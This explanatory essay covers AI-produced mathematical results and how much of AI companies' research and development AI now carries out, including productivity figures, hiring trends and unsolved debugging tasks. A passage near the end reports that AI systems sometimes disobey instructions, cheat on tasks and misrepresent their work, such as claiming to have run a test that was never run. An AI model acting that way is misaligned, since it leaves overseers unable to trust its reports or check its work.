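OpenAI's most recent major result is its disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. An internal model produced the disproof, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), and six papers dated 4 December 2026 present it. Two spaces match continuously if stretching and bending can turn one into the other, and they match smoothly if this can be done without creases. The conjecture was that any space matching the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. The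 papers construct "exotic" spheres that match it continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a Lean proof.

In September 2026, OpenAI also used a group of AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The agents found a case in which a vortex spirals inward and stretches until the equations' solution breaks down. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, so mathematicians still had something to add.

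Many of the other results needed hardly any direction. Torres cites Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine*, who compared Alpöge's months of work with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. If writing a prompt takes a few minutes, finding each of these results took almost no human labor. Understanding them and judging their importance took much longer.

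Companies choose which results to announce, so a list of successes doesn't show how often AI fails. But when Lean checks the proofs, failed attempts use computing power rather than experts' time.

A more serious worry is that AI might solve only the famous problems that suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thinks the Riemann proof resolves this worry, because people had named that problem as the one to watch for decades before it was solved. He adds that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035. This is good evidence against cherry-picking within mathematics, but it is weaker for science as a whole, where few problems have answers a computer can check.

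Yudkowsky also expects the methods to work for anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at improving AI. The Riemann proof gives this some support, but it took months of guidance from an expert in both mathematics and AI. If every hard problem needs such an expert, the supply of experts still limits how many problems AI can help solve.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

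In September 2026, before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, objected to the way AI companies use famous problems as a benchmark. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), they accept that AI can now solve major problems but argue that the companies' push to do so harms mathematics, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

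The Riemann proof closely fits their concern because it shows that the hypothesis is true, but nobody can yet explain why. According to Torres, Aaronson expects extracting the ideas from the code to take years.

Whether this slows down research depends on whether later researchers need only the result or also the techniques used to prove it. Mathematicians had already published many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems now hold even though nobody understands the proof. The proof's techniques may be more useful than the result, but somebody has to find them among 17 million lines before they can be used on other problems. In the 3SUM case, people who understood the algorithm soon got more out of it than the model had. Understanding can therefore help research advance, as well as being one of its goals. AI systems might also learn to extract and reuse the ideas, in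 which case mathematics could advance quickly while people understood a shrinking share of it.

Young mathematicians worry about their jobs. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI's large release of results on 6 October, and so before the Riemann proof.

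If AI only complemented mathematicians, it would probably make mathematical training more valuable. But the survey measures expectations, and respondents may have been wrong about the future or worried about other things, such as university budgets. Universities also hire mathematicians to teach, so the number of posts doesn't depend only on who can prove theorems. A fall in advertised research-only positions would be much stronger evidence of substitution.

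### How much of its own development AI does

AI companies use AI on a much larger scale. According to the news site Infobae, Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code rose from the low single digits at the start of 2025 to over 80% by May 2026. OpenAI says that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance. Google says that it uses AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas.

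The share of code written by AI measures only part of an engineer's job. An engineer may decide what a program should do, have AI write every line, and then test and correct it. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it. So the 90% figure by itself fits the sceptic's view of AI as a powerful tool.

Anthropic's estimate of who leads the work is more relevant. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completed autonomously, with only high-level human supervision. By that description, AI did the labor under human management.

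Anthropic made the estimate by having its own models rate the work. Models can rate far more of it than people could, but they can misjudge it. Suppose that in August they recognized all the work AI had led, but also credited AI with a tenth of the work people had led. The true share would be about 18%, rather than the estimated 26%.

If the models had misclassified a tenth of human-led work as AI-led in February, that month's figure would have been at least 10%, not under 1%. A constant error rate therefore can't explain the rise. A growing error rate could explain part of it. For example, human-led projects may have contained much more AI-written code by August, which would have made them look more like AI-led ones. Having people check a random sample from each month would show whether this happened.

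Even if the estimate is right, the immediate gain from AI-led work is moderate. If people lead the other 74% of the work and spend almost no time supervising AI, the company gets about 1.35 times (1 ÷ 0.74) as much done as those people would have done alone. The speed of the change is more striking than its size. If AI led 90% of the work, the same calculation would give a factor of ten.

### A hundredfold increase from a small start

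At OpenAI, the share of research computing power used for internal AI coding rose 100-fold over the six months to July 2026. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. If it ended at 20%, for example, it started at 0.2%. The increase shows that heavy use is recent, but not how large the share is now.

It is still useful evidence, because coding agents use chips that could otherwise run experiments, and OpenAI probably wouldn't have moved so many chips to the agents if it thought they contributed little. Cunningham and colleagues argue more generally that how a company divides its spending reflects what it believes each input adds. A company can be wrong about this, but it has more to lose from a mistake than a survey respondent does.

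### Output, time and progress

Estimates of AI's effect on its users' productivity have ranged from a slowdown to a large gain. The best-known early experiment is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and even afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

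The slowdown finding is out of date because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. The gap between what developers believed and what happened is still relevant, since most later figures are also people's own estimates. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of these estimates. The figure of 45 times in the table comes from Anthropic's securities filing.

| What was measured | When | Result |
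|---|---|---|
| Time to finish a task in METR's experiment | Early 2025 | 19% longer with AI |
| Productivity, as technical workers judged it in METR's survey | 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Productivity, as Anthropic's staff judged it | 2026 | About 4 times |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | About 8 times |
| Code contributed per Anthropic engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Third quarter of 2026 | Over 45 times |

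METR's developers overestimated their speed by about 50%. If people in 2026 overestimated by as much, the corrected gain in METR's survey would be between zero and about a third, and Anthropic's fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. This correction is rough. People may judge better now that they have more experience with AI, or worse because agents do so much of the work out of sight.

The larger figures in the table measure something else. Suppose an engineer spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the other 24 deciding what to build, reviewing results and talking to colleagues. AI then makes the coding eight times as fast.

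- The original week's coding takes two hours instead of 16, so the whole week's work takes 26 hours instead of 40. An engineer who uses the saved time for more of the same work gets about 1.5 times as much done.
- An engineer who instead goes on coding for 16 hours a week produces eight times as much code. But if every project also needs the same amount of deciding and reviewing as before, no more projects get finished.
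- Even the gain of 1.5 times applies only to people's work. If salaries are a third of research costs and the rest pays for computing power, total research effort rises by about 15%.

The same improvement in AI can thus show up as eight times as much code, 50% more work, or 15% more research effort. All three figures are correct, but only the last is close to the input that growth models use. Faster progress would also require the extra research to produce findings.

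Anthropic's code figures illustrate the problem. They rose from 8 times to over 45 times from one quarter to the next, but Anthropic's research can hardly have become more than five times as productive in that period. Part of the rise may come from counting code differently. AI also makes it easy to write programs that nobody would have bothered with before, such as a tool for a single experiment. These have some value, but less than the average program written in 2024.

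A company could measure the effect on research more directly by giving some teams last year's models and others this year's, and comparing the improvements they find. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomized trial of this kind because the feedback loop depends on how much each gain in capability adds to research. Existing estimates put that effect below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, though they mostly describe the period before AI led much of the work.

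### What hiring can show

If AI can replace researchers, AI companies should eventually need fewer of them. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. The number of researchers may have grown more slowly, since the totals include sales, administration and other staff.

These figures end too early to test the reply to the sceptic. Anthropic estimates that AI still led less than 1% of its research and development in February 2026. AI was therefore mostly assisting people throughout the period of rapid hiring, and both views predict that companies would want more staff then.

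Continued hiring in 2026 would also be consistent with both, because a team can grow even while AI fully replaces people in some tasks. In Fourie's model, with his central values, a team of 10 grows to about 14 when AI takes over 26% of its tasks. Companies may also hire because their revenue is growing or to keep rivals from hiring the same people.

Mathematics departments can't easily raise money to expand, and in Fourie's model, teams on a fixed budget shrink from the start. This could be why young mathematicians expect fewer jobs while AI companies compete for staff, even if AI is similarly capable in both fields.

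Comparing staff growth with progress would be more informative than counting staff. Suppose a company's staff and computing power have both been tripling every year, with salaries making up a third of research costs. If it stopped hiring but kept tripling its computing power, its research effort would grow only about 2.1-fold a year, and software progress should slow noticeably. If progress continued at the old rate, something would be doing the work that new hires would have done, and AI would be the obvious candidate.

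Companies could also report what kinds of staff they hire. A shift from engineers who write code to researchers who choose experiments would suggest that AI had taken over coding but not the choice of experiments. If companies hired fewer of both while research sped up, it would be hard to argue that AI is only a tool.

### Tasks on which AI still fails

AI is better at some parts of AI research than others. Tests published by AI companies show that models generally beat people at optimization problems, such as making a program run faster, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. But Cunningham and colleagues report that the models often fail at complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues report that even GPT-6 cannot complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers finish in hours or days.

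The difference probably has to do with feedback. In an optimization problem, every attempt gets a score, so a system can try many changes and keep the ones that help. When a training run goes wrong for an unknown reason, most attempts to fix it fail and give little hint of what to try next. A person may recognize the problem from an earlier project or notice that a result looks odd.

AI can do part of the work of judging research as well as carrying it out, although the evidence is mixed. In one study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with people's ideas. In another study, AI showed weaknesses in both judgment and execution. In some situations, AI predicts better than experts which research ideas will work, and an automated system has written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference.

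Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. These failures may matter more than honest mistakes, because a researcher who is wrong but reports honestly is easier to supervise than one who claims to have run a test and didn't. A proof checker catches false claims in mathematics, but in AI research people still have to look for them, which adds to the work of verification.

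These remaining tasks may take up only a small part of a researcher's week, but as weak links they could still limit the whole project. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. To do this, AI will have to keep working for longer, find out why a long project has gone wrong, and report truthfully what it did.
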